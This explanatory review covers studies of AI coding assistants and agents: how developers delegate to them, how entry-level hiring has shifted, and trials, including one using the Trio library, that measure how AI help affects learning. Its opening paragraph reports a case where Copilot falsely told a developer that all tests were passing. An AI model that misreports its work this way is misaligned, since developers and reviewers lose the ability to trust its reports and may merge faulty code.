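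In one case, a peripheral developer told Copilot that its change was failing the project's tests. Copilot replied that all tests were now passing, but they were not. After several more attempts, the developer merged the change with two checks still failing. However, a peripheral developer may be an expert who is new to the project, so these differences may reflect familiarity with the code as much as general skill.

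The evidence on actual harm is less alarming. At the company that doubled its output, developers did not reverse a larger share of changes after the shift to AI review, and He and colleagues found no sign that AI-written changes led to more bug fixes in the next two weeks. The AI reviewers may have caught problems that human reviewers no longer looked for. However, these measures would miss faults that surface months later and code that works but is hard to maintain.

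### How developers work with agents now

Developers who use agents typically specify a task, delegate it, review the result and test it. For example, if a shop wants to let customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet, the developer first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. It might require that customers see only their own orders, that the file include canceled orders, and that a customer with no orders get an empty file instead of an error.

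The developer then gives the specification to an agent. In review, she might notice that the code checks whether a customer has logged in but not whether the requested orders belong to that customer. To test for this, she logs in as one customer and requests another's orders. A test with a single customer would have passed, so testing would reveal the fault only if someone thought to use two.

*Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) describes agents taking a larger part in every stage of development. They draft the specification from a short statement of intent, propose designs, and write the code and tests, while people choose between designs, review the code and approve its release. Bhati compares the developer's new role to that of a senior engineer or team leader. A beginner who starts with agents therefore has to make decisions that developers used to make only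 after years of writing code.

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 more between August and October 2025. "Vibe coding" means trusting the AI instead of reviewing its code carefully. Of the 11 developers who were building new features, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one wrote a plan and asked the agent to polish it. Some limited the agent to one step at a time.

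The developers reviewed the agent's code differently depending on their expertise. Nine worked within their expertise and carefully checked every change the agent made. Three worked outside it and did not always read the code. They instead watched the agent's decisions and the program's behavior, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain a project he did not know.

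Even professionals read less of the code when they lacked the relevant knowledge, but they could draw on general engineering experience. Survey respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time. They considered agents suitable for clearly described, straightforward tasks but less so for complex ones. The researchers recruited them from people active on AI projects, so they may be more enthusiastic than most developers, and agents have improved a lot since. Human review later fell at the company that doubled its output, which suggests that close checking may not last, although the company's records covered colleagues' reviews and not how carefully developers read their own agents' code.

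Working with an agent can also involve a lot of waiting. One high-ranking Microsoft engineer said that a coding task often took five to ten clarifying requests, plus several more to report errors, and that each round took 10 to 15 minutes. The engineer found the waits useful because they left time to review colleagues' code or attend meetings. A junior engineer with less of that work would probably benefit less.

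### Entry-level hiring and enrollment

Hiring of entry-level software developers has slowed, according to *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Enrollment in computer and information science at four-year US institutions was more than 8% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier. Job postings for software developers fell over the same period.

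AI is a plausible cause of slower hiring of new developers, because companies often give them small, clearly defined tasks, which agents do well. Bhati summarizes an Anthropic analysis that found hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into the occupations most exposed to AI had slowed by about 14% compared with what it would otherwise have expected. The same analysis found no clear rise in unemployment in those occupations. The 14% figure covers exposed occupations in general, so it does not show how much hiring of programmers fell.

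Other causes could produce the same pattern. Companies that are cutting costs or think they overhired in earlier years can stop recruiting beginners without dismissing anyone. AI may also reduce hiring before it replaces any work, if managers leave posts empty because they expect agents to do those jobs. The company studies offer little evidence that juniors benefit less from AI, since junior engineers gained more at Microsoft and not significantly less at the other company. But if review is the bottleneck, a company might still prefer to hire people who can already check code.

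The cause of the fall in enrollment is even harder to establish. Students may avoid computer science because they expect AI to do the work, or because they see fewer job advertisements, which may or may not be due to AI. Some may still be learning to program while majoring in another subject. Northwestern University has fewer new computer science majors, but its computer science department is teaching more students from other subjects and trying to hire three more professors.

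Better evidence on hiring would come from comparing companies that adopted agents at different times and checking whether junior hiring fell relative to senior hiring at each company after adoption. Neither the Microsoft study nor the study of the company that doubled its output covered hiring.

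## Developers learning a new Python library with an AI assistant

The company studies measured what developers produced with AI, but not what the same people could do without it. To test this, Shen and Tamkin asked working developers to code with a library that none of them had used, let half of them use a chat assistant, and then quizzed everyone without AI. The developers who had the assistant scored lower on the quiz and did not finish the coding significantly faster.

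### Trio and its central idea

Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a website. Shen and Tamkin chose it because it is less well known than asyncio, the usual Python tool for this, and because learning it requires more than fluency in Python. Its designers also meant it to be easy to use, which suits an experiment that lasts about an hour.

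Trio's central idea is the nursery, a block of code that starts several tasks and does not end until all of them have finished. This program runs two pretend downloads, one lasting three seconds and the other one second:

```python
import trio

async def download(name, seconds):
    await trio.sleep(seconds)
    print(name, "finished")

async def main():
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
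        nursery.start_soon(download, "photo", 3)
        nursery.start_soon(download, "song", 1)
    print("everything finished")

trio.run(main)
```

Both downloads start at almost the same time. The song finishes after one second and the photo after three, and then the program prints its last line. The downloads would take four seconds if they ran one after the other. If one task fails with an error that the program doesn't handle, the nursery cancels the others.

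The word `await` causes much of the trouble. Calling an asynchronous function in Python only prepares it to run. Putting `await` in front makes it run and lets other tasks work in the meantime. If a programmer leaves out the `await` before `trio.sleep`, neither download waits, and the program immediately prints that everything has finished. Python warns that the coroutine (the prepared but unrun function) "was never awaited", but the program doesn't crash. Trio's tutorial demonstrates the same mistake with a function that should sleep for six seconds but finishes after 0.00. On Python's bug tracker, Trio's creator wrote that most people will forget an `await` sooner or later, and that the resulting messages use the word "coroutine", which he never uses when he teaches Trio.

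A debugging question tests whether someone can find a fault like this by reading the code. For example, they might have to work out why the program above, without its `await`, ends at once instead of after three seconds. A developer who has traced the warning to its cause before will probably know where to look, but one whose assistant wrote a correct program the first time may never have seen the warning. Like the faulty temperature program, this one runs without crashing, so a careless reviewer could easily approve it.

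### What the participants did

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people through a crowdworking platform and paid each of them $150. All had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least once a week and had tried AI coding assistants. Anthropic, whose fellowship program hosted the research, describes them in its summary as mostly junior, but 29 of them had at least seven years of coding experience and only four had three years or less. They were new to the library in the study, but about three-quarters had already used asyncio.

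Participants first did a short warm-up exercise in ordinary Python without AI. They then had 35 minutes for two Trio tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, which requires a nursery. The second was to write a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions, some starter code and web search. The researchers also gave 26 randomly chosen participants a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and that a quiz would follow.

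The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered seven Trio concepts, such as when to use `await` and what happens to a parent task when a child task fails. It tested debugging, code reading and conceptual understanding. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because syntax errors are easy to fix by searching the web or asking an AI, and they wanted to measure the skills people need to supervise AI-written code.

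### Participants who used AI when told not to

Getting a fair comparison took four pilot studies. In the first, with 39 people, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, giving it the instructions and pasting its answers back in. The researchers made the rule more explicit for the second pilot, with 107 people, but about 25% still broke it, some of them on the quiz as well. Participants could not record their screens on that platform, so the researchers moved to one where they could. The recordings confirmed that the no-AI group was working without AI.

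This kind of cheating can distort a result in either direction. People in the no-AI group who let AI do the tasks presumably learn no more than the AI group, which shrinks the measured gap. If AI lowers quiz scores by 15 points and a quarter of the no-AI group secretly uses it for the tasks, the measured gap will be about 11 points. But people who use AI on the quiz get higher scores than they earned, and if more of them are in the no-AI group, AI will look more harmful than it is.

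The pilot participants were paid adults who knew the rule against using AI, yet about a third broke it, and clearer warnings only reduced that share to a quarter. Students doing homework have a grade at stake and their screens usually aren't recorded, so teachers who ban AI from homework should not assume that their students are practicing without it.

In the third pilot, with 20 people, participants scrolled through the quiz to find answers to some questions in the code shown for others, so the researchers split the quiz into separate pages. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, because participants with AI completed more tasks and so encountered more of the concepts.

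In the fourth pilot, also with 20 people, the AI group was much faster (d = 1.11) and scored far lower on the quiz (d = 1.7). Many people in the group without AI struggled with Python syntax unrelated to Trio, and only 60% of that group finished both tasks, compared with 90% of the AI group. The researchers added syntax hints for the main trial. They also planned for a quiz effect half as large as the pilot's, because effects measured in small pilots tend to be too large.

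### Time and quiz scores

In the main trial, the AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the no-AI group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). The comparison probably understates how much time AI saved, because four of the 26 people without AI reached the 35-minute limit before finishing the second task and would have needed longer. Everyone with AI finished it.

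The quiz results were much clearer. Out of 27 points, the AI group scored 4.15 lower on average (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group would outscore only about 23% of the no-AI group. Adjusting for warm-up speed barely changed the effect (d = 0.725), and the no-AI group scored higher at every level of experience.

The published figures for this gap do not quite agree. Shen and Tamkin call it 17%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%, which differ by 17 points, but its chart shows the no-AI group at about 65%. The 17% doesn't work as a relative drop either, because going from 67 to 50 is a drop of about a quarter. Shen and Tamkin revised the paper on February 1, 2026, but the only corrections they list are to a table describing the participants and to a link. The 15-point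 figure is safer because it comes directly from the scores, though the difference between 15 and 17 matters little in practice.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. That fits the fact that both groups had read plenty of code but the no-AI group had spent more time fixing it. This breakdown is weaker evidence than the overall result, because the researchers had not planned it in advance and the 14 questions include only a handful of each kind.

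People without AI also rated their own learning higher. Unlike METR's developers, who misjudged how AI affected their speed, these participants had impressions that matched their scores, but this may be because they gave the ratings after the quiz had shown them what they did not know. Several people in the AI group left comments consistent with their lower ratings. One felt "lazy" and said they had read the Trio introduction less closely than usual, and another wrote that there were still many gaps in their understanding.

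### Six ways of using the assistant

Participants with AI used it in very different ways. Of the 25 whose recordings were available, 21 asked for at least one explanation, 16 asked for code, and four asked only for code. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and identified six patterns of use, based on what participants asked, how often they asked, and how much of the time they were actively coding.

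| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| AI delegation | Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
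| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups add up to 24 people, two fewer than the full AI group. The delegators and the two people in the last row of the table began in almost the same way, by having AI write the code. Those two then asked questions about the code. They took less than five minutes longer than the delegators and scored more than twice as high.

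Weighted by group size, the three low-scoring patterns average about 33% and the three high-scoring ones about 69%, slightly above the no-AI group. The trial cannot show that AI did no harm to people who asked it to explain things, because only access to the assistant was randomly assigned and participants chose how to use it. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of experiments on AI and learning, that stronger or more motivated learners may be the ones who seek explanations. Anthropic also makes no causal claim about the patterns in its summary.

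Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 12 people in the high-scoring patterns were the 12 who would have done best without AI. The no-AI group averaged about 66%, and the effect size implies a standard deviation of about 21 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the better half of the group would average about 83% and the weaker half about 49%. AI would then have lowered the stronger half's average by 14 points and the weaker half's by 16, so how people used it would have made little difference. Ability surely did not sort people this neatly, but the table fits this explanation about as well as it fits the idea that asking the AI to explain things protects learning.

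The four people who kept asking AI to fix their code were the slowest group and scored lowest. Their difficulties may have led them to rely on AI, rather than the reverse, since people who are already lost ask for help more often. Shen and Tamkin found that participants who devoted a larger share of their questions to debugging scored lower (r = −0.41, p = 0.043), but that correlation rests on only nine debugging questions from the whole group.

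The small groups are also a problem. With a standard deviation of 21 points, the average of two people will typically miss the true average for people like them by about 15 points, so two other volunteers could easily have averaged 70% or 100% instead of 86%.

### An experiment that required explanations

To find out whether the way people use AI affects what they learn, researchers have to assign people different ways of using it. Sankaranarayanan (2026) did this with 78 people in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, the closest study to a replication of the Trio trial. The participants were students of computing and related subjects and recent graduates of coding bootcamps. All knew basic JavaScript, but none had professional experience with React, a JavaScript library for building interactive web pages.

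Participants had 90 minutes to build a web page where students could sign up for courses. One group worked without AI. Another used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. The third had the same tool but had to explain why any AI code worked before it could go into their program. A second AI model graded each explanation from 1 to 5 and unlocked the code if the score was at least 3. Writing that a button adds the course when clicked earned a 1, while explaining that `await` makes the page wait for the database to confirm before it updates the list earned a 3. Participants in this group needed 2.4 attempts on average, guided by hints from the grading model, and most found the requirement annoying at first.

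Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI for everyone and inserted a fault into each program. He removed the `await` from the database requests and deleted the code that undid a failed enrollment. A course would now appear on the student's list but vanish when the page was refreshed. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the fault.

| Group | Average score for the finished page | Average building time | Repaired the fault without AI |
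|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 88 min | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 min | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI with required explanations | 89% | 65 min | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The no-AI group is not quite comparable with the AI groups. By Sankaranarayanan's measure of progress, it had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out, so its members were probably repairing smaller programs. The two AI groups had the same tool and pages of similar quality, and participants were randomly assigned to the one that had to explain or the one that did not. The groups' repair rates differed by 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 63. This is considerably better evidence that some ways of using AI preserve skill than the six patterns are.

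The result may not carry over to other faults, though. The question that blocked the AI's code asked how the code handled updates, which is also where Sankaranarayanan inserted the fault. Of those who had to explain and then fixed the fault, 64% said that the requirement was the only reason they knew where to look. They may have come to understand their program better in general, or they may just have had a very good hint about where the fault would be. Sankaranarayanan also concedes that slowing people down could have helped by itself, since this group spent 16 minutes longer on the page than those who used AI freely.

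### Learning from errors

Shen and Tamkin think the no-AI group learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them alone. The median participant without AI hit three errors, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Twelve people finished both tasks without an error, and ten of them had AI.

The kind of error matters too. Most errors were slips such as a misspelled name, which people corrected in seconds. But the no-AI group ran into many more errors that come from misunderstanding Trio, such as the warning about a missing `await`. Another appears when a programmer writes `nursery.start_soon(download("photo", 3))`, which calls the function too early and hands Trio the result instead of the function. To get past these errors, a developer has to work out the difference between preparing a function and running it, which the quiz tested directly.

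How participants used the AI's code supports the same conclusion. Nine pasted it in and nine typed it out by hand, and the two groups scored about the same on the quiz. Typing out a finished program takes time and attention, but it doesn't require making decisions or finding out why something failed. Fan connects findings like these to "desirable difficulties", psychologists' term for conditions that make practice feel harder but often make the learning last longer.

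The explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The groups differed in other ways that could have produced the gap. For instance, the no-AI group spent more time writing code, and at least one person with AI read the introduction less carefully. In Sankaranarayanan's study, people who had to explain the AI's code did nearly as well at the repair as those who had written everything themselves, which suggests that running into errors is not the only way to understand code. Perhaps learners need to work out why the code does what it does, and errors are the most common thing that makes them do so. This matters to teachers because if errors are essential, beginners have to write code without AI, but if working out the reasons is enough, a well-designed assistant could ask learners to explain them.

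### How much weight the trial can bear

With 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the effect of 0.738 runs from about 0.2 to 1.3. The true effect could be small or very large, but it is unlikely to be zero. The last pilot and a much larger set of experiments outside programming offer some support, since both found effects in the same direction. In those experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After only about ten minutes of AI help, people who then worked without it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it.

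Participants took the quiz immediately after the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not predict skill months later. The gap could fade as people use Trio again, or widen if they forget more quickly what they learned without struggle. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) provides some evidence that such gaps last beyond the session. In that experiment, programming students who had worked without AI scored higher both on a quiz right after the session and on a later one.

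The instructions probably made the effect larger than it would be for someone who wanted to learn Trio. Participants were paid the same whatever they scored, had no need of the library afterward, and were told to work quickly. One wrote that the time limit had made them put less effort into understanding than they normally would. AI lets people in a hurry skip the learning, an option the no-AI group didn't have. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), an essay-writing experiment in which both groups spent equal time on the material, even found that AI access raised later test scores. Still, people at work are often in a hurry too. The engineers whose company told them to double their output had at least as much reason to delegate as these participants did.

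Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, accepts that people who hand a task to AI learn less from it, but he disputes the finding about speed. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, he points out that about half of the AI group spent time retyping the AI's code by hand. Without them, he calculates, the AI group was 25% faster. This comparison has the same weakness as the six patterns, because the people who pasted code or wrote their own chose to do so and may have been quicker anyway. But he is surely right that we can learn little about coding agents from the retyping, since agents put the code into the file themselves.

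Goedecke also argues that a developer who learns less from each task might learn more overall by doing more tasks. If AI users learned 75% as much per task, they would break even by completing a third more tasks. The Trio figures are less favorable. Nobody knows what participants would have scored on the quiz beforehand, but those who already knew asyncio would presumably have got some of it right. If the starting score was 30%, the no-AI group would have gained about 35 points from the tasks and the AI group about 20, or 57% as much. The AI group would need to do about 1.75 times as many tasks in the same time to catch up, and it was only about 8% faster. A coding agent might well make developers 1.75 times as fast, but they would probably also learn less from each task.

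### Coding agents

GPT-4o was already an old model at the time of the trial, and Goedecke wonders whether a better one would have caused the AI group fewer problems. A better model would probably have changed little for people who delegated, since GPT-4o could already write both programs correctly. A newer model might give better explanations to people who ask for them. But if people learn from errors, a model that makes fewer of them would leave them even less to learn from.

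Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant in their study did. Their participants had to decide what to ask, and some spent several minutes composing a single question while rereading the task. That slowed them down, but it may have helped them understand the task. An agent that does the whole task from one request removes most of that thinking. Shen and Tamkin therefore describe their result as a lower bound on how much thinking people hand over to AI.

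A trial published in July 2026 tested part of this prediction. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the program themselves. The students did not know that they would later be asked about their own code.

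The students with the agent built more accurate games faster. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, which covered, for instance, which functions were in their program, what a given piece was for, and how altering it would change the game. The agent users had been able to read a summary of every change and accept or reject it.

Next, the students had to add features to their own game, such as a reset button and a new way to win, with only the restricted chatbot to help. The agent users did about as well as the others, and slightly better on average, because starting from a better program roughly made up for their weaker understanding of the code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse. The unadjusted result may matter more in a workplace, but a teacher would care more about the adjusted one,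 because the better starting program was the agent's work.

This does not show that agents harm learning more than the assistant in the Trio trial did, because the chatbot here was far more limited than that assistant, GPT-4o, which would write a complete solution for anyone who asked. Balepur and colleagues also did not include a group without AI, partly because people in such groups so often use AI anyway. They measured how well students understood a program they had just made, rather than a skill they could use on the next one.

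The seven agent users who reviewed the code more carefully, approving changes file by file, answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who accepted changes by sending the next request. The careful reviewers also tended to know more about web programming at the start, so the caution about the six patterns applies here too. They still scored below the average student who had used the chatbot and written the code.

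## Beginners in experiments: children using Codex, a 48-hour recall test and pooled exam results

The people in the Trio experiment already knew Python and were learning one new library. Children and first-year students are still learning what a loop is, so AI might harm their learning more because they have less knowledge to rely on when it writes the code. Experiments with beginners have given mixed results. AI did no measurable harm in an early trial with schoolchildren, but in a 2026 trial, students who had used it remembered less two days later.

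### Children learning Python with Codex

Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) ran what they describe, in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, as the first controlled comparison of beginners learning to program with and without an AI code generator. They used Codex, an OpenAI model that turned a typed description into code, not the coding agent to which OpenAI later gave the same name. Codex is primitive by current standards, but it solved 41 of the trial's 45 beginner exercises from the task description alone.

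The 69 learners were 10 to 17 years old and came from coding camps in two North American cities. None had written programs as text, though most had used a system such as Scratch, in which children build programs by joining blocks. The trial consisted of ten online sessions over three weeks. In the first session, everyone had a Scratch lesson and a test on it. The researchers then paired learners with similar scores and randomly assigned one of each pair to the Codex group. Ninety children started and 21 dropped out, which left 33 with Codex and 36 without.

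Seven practice sessions followed. In each of the 45 exercises the learner wrote a short program and then had to change it. The Codex group could type a request and have code appear in the editor while writing the program, but everyone made the changes by hand. The researchers checked each program as it came in and sent wrong ones back with a comment, without seeing which group the learner was in. A day after the last practice session everyone took a test without AI, and a week later they took another with new tasks.

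| Task | Codex group | No-AI group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code in practice (Codex allowed) | 80.1% | 44.4% | 1.67 |
| Changing code in practice (no AI) | 66.2% | 58.4% | 0.31 |
| Writing code, next-day test | 61.3% | 62.9% | −0.05 |
| Changing code, next-day test | 59.7% | 59.3% | 0.01 |
| Writing code, a week later | 59.1% | 49.8% | 0.28 |
| Changing code, a week later | 47.5% | 34.8% | 0.41 |

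Only the gap in the first row is statistically significant. Codex gave the children a very large advantage while they had it, but the advantage was gone by the next day. The 0.41 SD gain a week later is weak evidence of a benefit at best, because a gap that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time if Codex made no difference.

### Why the trial found no harm

The most likely reason is that the children had to modify each program by hand straight after writing it. For example, a learner who had Codex write the temperature program might next have to count only the days that were more than two degrees warmer than the day before. She would need to find the line that compares two days, work out which day each part refers to, and change the comparison herself. Kazemitabaar and colleagues liken this to "use-modify-create", a teaching sequence in which beginners run a working program, then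 change it, and only later write their own.

Many of the children delegated freely, so their own restraint doesn't explain the result. They used Codex on about three-quarters of the writing tasks, and in half of those they handed in its code unchanged. About a third of their requests were exact copies of the task description. If the exercises had ended with the writing tasks, the trial would have been much closer to the Trio experiment and might have found the same harm. Sankaranarayanan made learners explain AI code before they could use it, and this compulsory thinking right after the AI's work may have preserved their skill in a similar way.

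The children without Codex also had support. Both groups received about the same amount of feedback from the researchers, and a learner who was stuck could skip a writing task after a few minutes, see the correct solution and use it as the starting point for the changes. The trial therefore compared two kinds of supported practice, and both groups studied some code they had not written.

The Codex group also got through more material, with 23 of 33 children finishing the exercises on lists, the last topic, compared with 9 of 36 in the no-AI group. This may explain why the Codex group did better on the multiple-choice questions about lists the next day, with 32% correct against 13%. In calculating test scores, the researchers left out any topic a learner had covered less than half of. That probably helped the no-AI group's average, since more of its children had the hardest topic left out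 of their scores.

Among children who had scored well on the Scratch test, those who had practiced with Codex did significantly better a week later than those who had not. Codex made little difference to the weaker half. The researchers suggest that the stronger children already understood loops and conditions, and that Codex showed them how to write the same ideas in Python. Each subgroup had only 16 to 18 children, so the result needs to be replicated before teachers rely on it.

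The trial was also too small for its main result to rule out moderate harm from Codex. The 95% confidence interval around the next-day effect of −0.05 runs from about −0.5 to +0.4. No group used Codex without the follow-up changes, so the trial could not test whether those changes protected learning. The tests covered only topics the children had practiced, so they could not show whether Codex affected how well the children handled new ones.

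One child complained that the tool didn't explain why the code was written as it was, and another wanted step-by-step hints and time to think before seeing the answer.

### Testing students again after 48 hours

A September 2026 experiment at the University of New South Wales did find a loss. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* describes 59 computer science students who were taking or had just finished their first programming course. The researchers analyzed results from 55 of them, 29 with AI and 26 without.

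The students had 30 minutes to complete three unfinished C functions, each harder than the last. One group could use ChatGPT running on GPT-4.5, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off. Afterward, without seeing their code, the students answered ten open questions, some on general programming ideas and others on details of the programs they had just submitted. Three markers scored every answer without knowing which group the student was in. Forty-eight hours later, the students answered the same questions online.

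| Measure | ChatGPT group | No-AI group | Effect size (AI minus no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the three tasks | 89% | 69% | +1.24 |
| Recall straight afterward | 41% | 53% | −0.71 |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% | −0.77 |

The AI group trailed by about as much as in the Trio experiment. Both groups forgot very little over the two days, and the difference in how much they forgot was well within chance. The AI group was therefore behind because it had learned less during the session, and it didn't catch up afterward. But answering the first round of questions was also practice at remembering, which may have slowed forgetting in both groups. Without it, the gap might have widened or narrowed.

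The groups differed most when students were asked to write down a line of their own code. Straight after the session, 85% of the no-AI group and 48% of the ChatGPT group could do this accurately. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line, even in part, compared with 4% of the no-AI group. On average, the ChatGPT users considered 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% for the no-AI group.

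The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes against 24. Nobody can tell from this experiment whether the students remembered less because AI did the thinking or because they finished sooner. The researchers deliberately did not adjust the scores for time, because ChatGPT was the reason those students finished early and the adjustment would have removed part of its effect. The unadjusted figure is the right one for a teacher who wants to know how doing homework with AI affects students, since most students will not use the eight minutes they save to study the same topic. The result is less discouraging for a student who would. Per minute of work, the ChatGPT group scored slightly more on the recall questions (41 / 16.4 = 2.5 points, against 53 / 24.1 = 2.2), although some of those points came from things the students already knew.

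The averages also combine two kinds of users. Fifteen of the 29 ChatGPT users pasted in the task and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. The researchers had not planned to compare these groups. They excluded one more student, who had asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give only questions and hints. The conversation kept repeating itself, and the student ran out of time before the third task. A learner who tries to use a general chatbot responsibly can evidently do worse in the short term than one who just asks for the answer.

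The recall questions mostly tested memory of one piece of work. A student might forget every line of a function and still write a similar one the next week. The children in the Codex trial had to write and change new programs, which is a better test of skill, so the two results conflict less directly than they seem to. The New South Wales students also had nothing at stake in the recall questions and did no follow-up work on their code.

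### Beginners and intermediates

It is unclear whether people need some programming skill before they can use AI safely. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities* with 24 undergraduates at a Canadian university, 12 beginners and 12 with more experience. Half of each group could use ChatGPT with the older GPT-3.5 model, and the other half could use ordinary websites.

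Everyone watched a ten-minute video about the sliding window technique and then had 30 minutes to apply it. Suppose a program has to find the longest run of days whose temperatures all lie within 3 degrees of each other. It could check every possible run, but a sliding window tracks one run at a time, adding the next day on the right and dropping days from the left whenever the range exceeds 3 degrees. For the list 12, 15, 14, 18, the window grows to cover the first three days and shrinks when it reaches 18, so the longest run is three days.

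The researchers ran each student's program on 500 test cases. Beginners with ChatGPT passed 411 on average, and those without it passed 81. More experienced students, who had studied programming for years, passed 291 whether or not they used ChatGPT.

To measure understanding, the researchers asked the students to explain their solution and how it used the technique from the video, and rated each answer strong, partial or weak. Four of the six beginners with ChatGPT gave a weak explanation of their solution, compared with one of the six without it. Intermediates who used ChatGPT also showed less understanding than those who didn't. All six who worked without it showed at least a partial understanding of both their solution and the technique, while half of those who used it were weak on both.

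Chen and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT may have helped beginners with the general technique, because one of the six who used it gave a strong explanation of the technique and none of the six without it did. But three of the six with ChatGPT were weak on the technique, compared with one of the six without. The groups are too small to show whether ChatGPT helped. A weak rating may sometimes reflect a student who did not bother to write much, such as one who explained the solution only by reporting that ChatGPT had written it.

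Six of the 12 ChatGPT users pasted in the whole problem and passed 495 of the 500 test cases on average. The other six asked for the program piece by piece, following their own plans, and passed an average of 207. Several of these plans were wrong, and ChatGPT wrote code that followed them. Only one of the 12 showed a strong understanding. That student had pasted in the whole problem, then asked for detailed explanations and read them. The two best performers in the Trio experiment had worked the same way.

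### Larger trials

The largest recent trial with beginners found neither gain nor loss. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) reports on a 90-minute exercise that researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) gave students in an introductory course. According to TUM's *Study Results*, the students had to write a program that adds up numbers in several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time. One group had Iris, an AI tutor that gives hints but holds back the full solution. Another had unrestricted ChatGPT, and a third had only ordinary web resources.

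Both AI groups scored higher on the exercise, but they did not learn more. Contractor and Reyes, who collected randomized trials of AI and learning to compare with their own, calculate that the effect on the unassisted knowledge test was −0.07 SD for the tutor and −0.01 SD for ChatGPT. The tutor, which gave hints, was no better for learning than ChatGPT, which would write everything, although only the tutor increased students' interest in the work itself. The trial began with 452 students, but the researchers analyzed only 275. If the exclusions fell unevenly across the three groups, they could have hidden a difference.

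*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) reports two laboratory experiments in which university students practiced Python with or without ChatGPT and then took a test without it. Contractor and Reyes estimate effects of +0.25 SD in the first (107 students) and +0.42 SD in the second (69 students), neither statistically significant. Among the 94 students who had ChatGPT, those who asked for more solutions solved a smaller share of the material they had covered, and those who asked for more explanations solved a larger share. But as in the Trio experiment, the students chose what to ask for.

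Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, in various subjects, in which researchers instead randomly steered learners toward different ways of using the same AI tool. Steering them toward explanations rather than finished answers raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The experiment with the Munich tutor was one of the two exceptions.

The trial in *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver, 2025) is not solid enough to add much. Two sections of a first course, 27 students in all, took turns using ChatGPT on two assignments in C. The ChatGPT users finished much faster both times. On the concept questions, they did no better overall after the first assignment and somewhat better after the second. But the students had picked their own sections, and the published scores for code quality are inconsistent. According to the text, the ChatGPT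 users wrote better code on the second assignment, but in the table of averages the other section scored higher in four of five categories.

### Pooling the studies

With single trials this small and this divided, researchers turn to meta-analysis, which combines the effect sizes from many studies into one weighted average. The simplest method gives each study a weight that depends only on its size. Maier and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from one setting to another, as it plausibly does between a camp for 12-year-olds and a university course:

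```
pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights
weight = 1 / (v + t)
```

Here v is the study's sampling variance, which shrinks as the study grows, and t is the variance of the true effects between settings. A study with two groups of 20 has a v of about 0.1, and one with two groups of 200 has a v of about 0.01. If t were zero, the larger study would count ten times as much. If t is 0.25, the value Maier and colleagues estimated for the learning studies, the weights are 2.9 and 3.8, so the larger study counts only about a third more. When results differ this much between settings, a few very large trials cannot estimate the average precisely, and researchers need evidence from many settings.

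| Outcome | Studies | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 14 | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.58 |
| Learning, all exams | 10 | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |
| Learning, AI allowed in the exam | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
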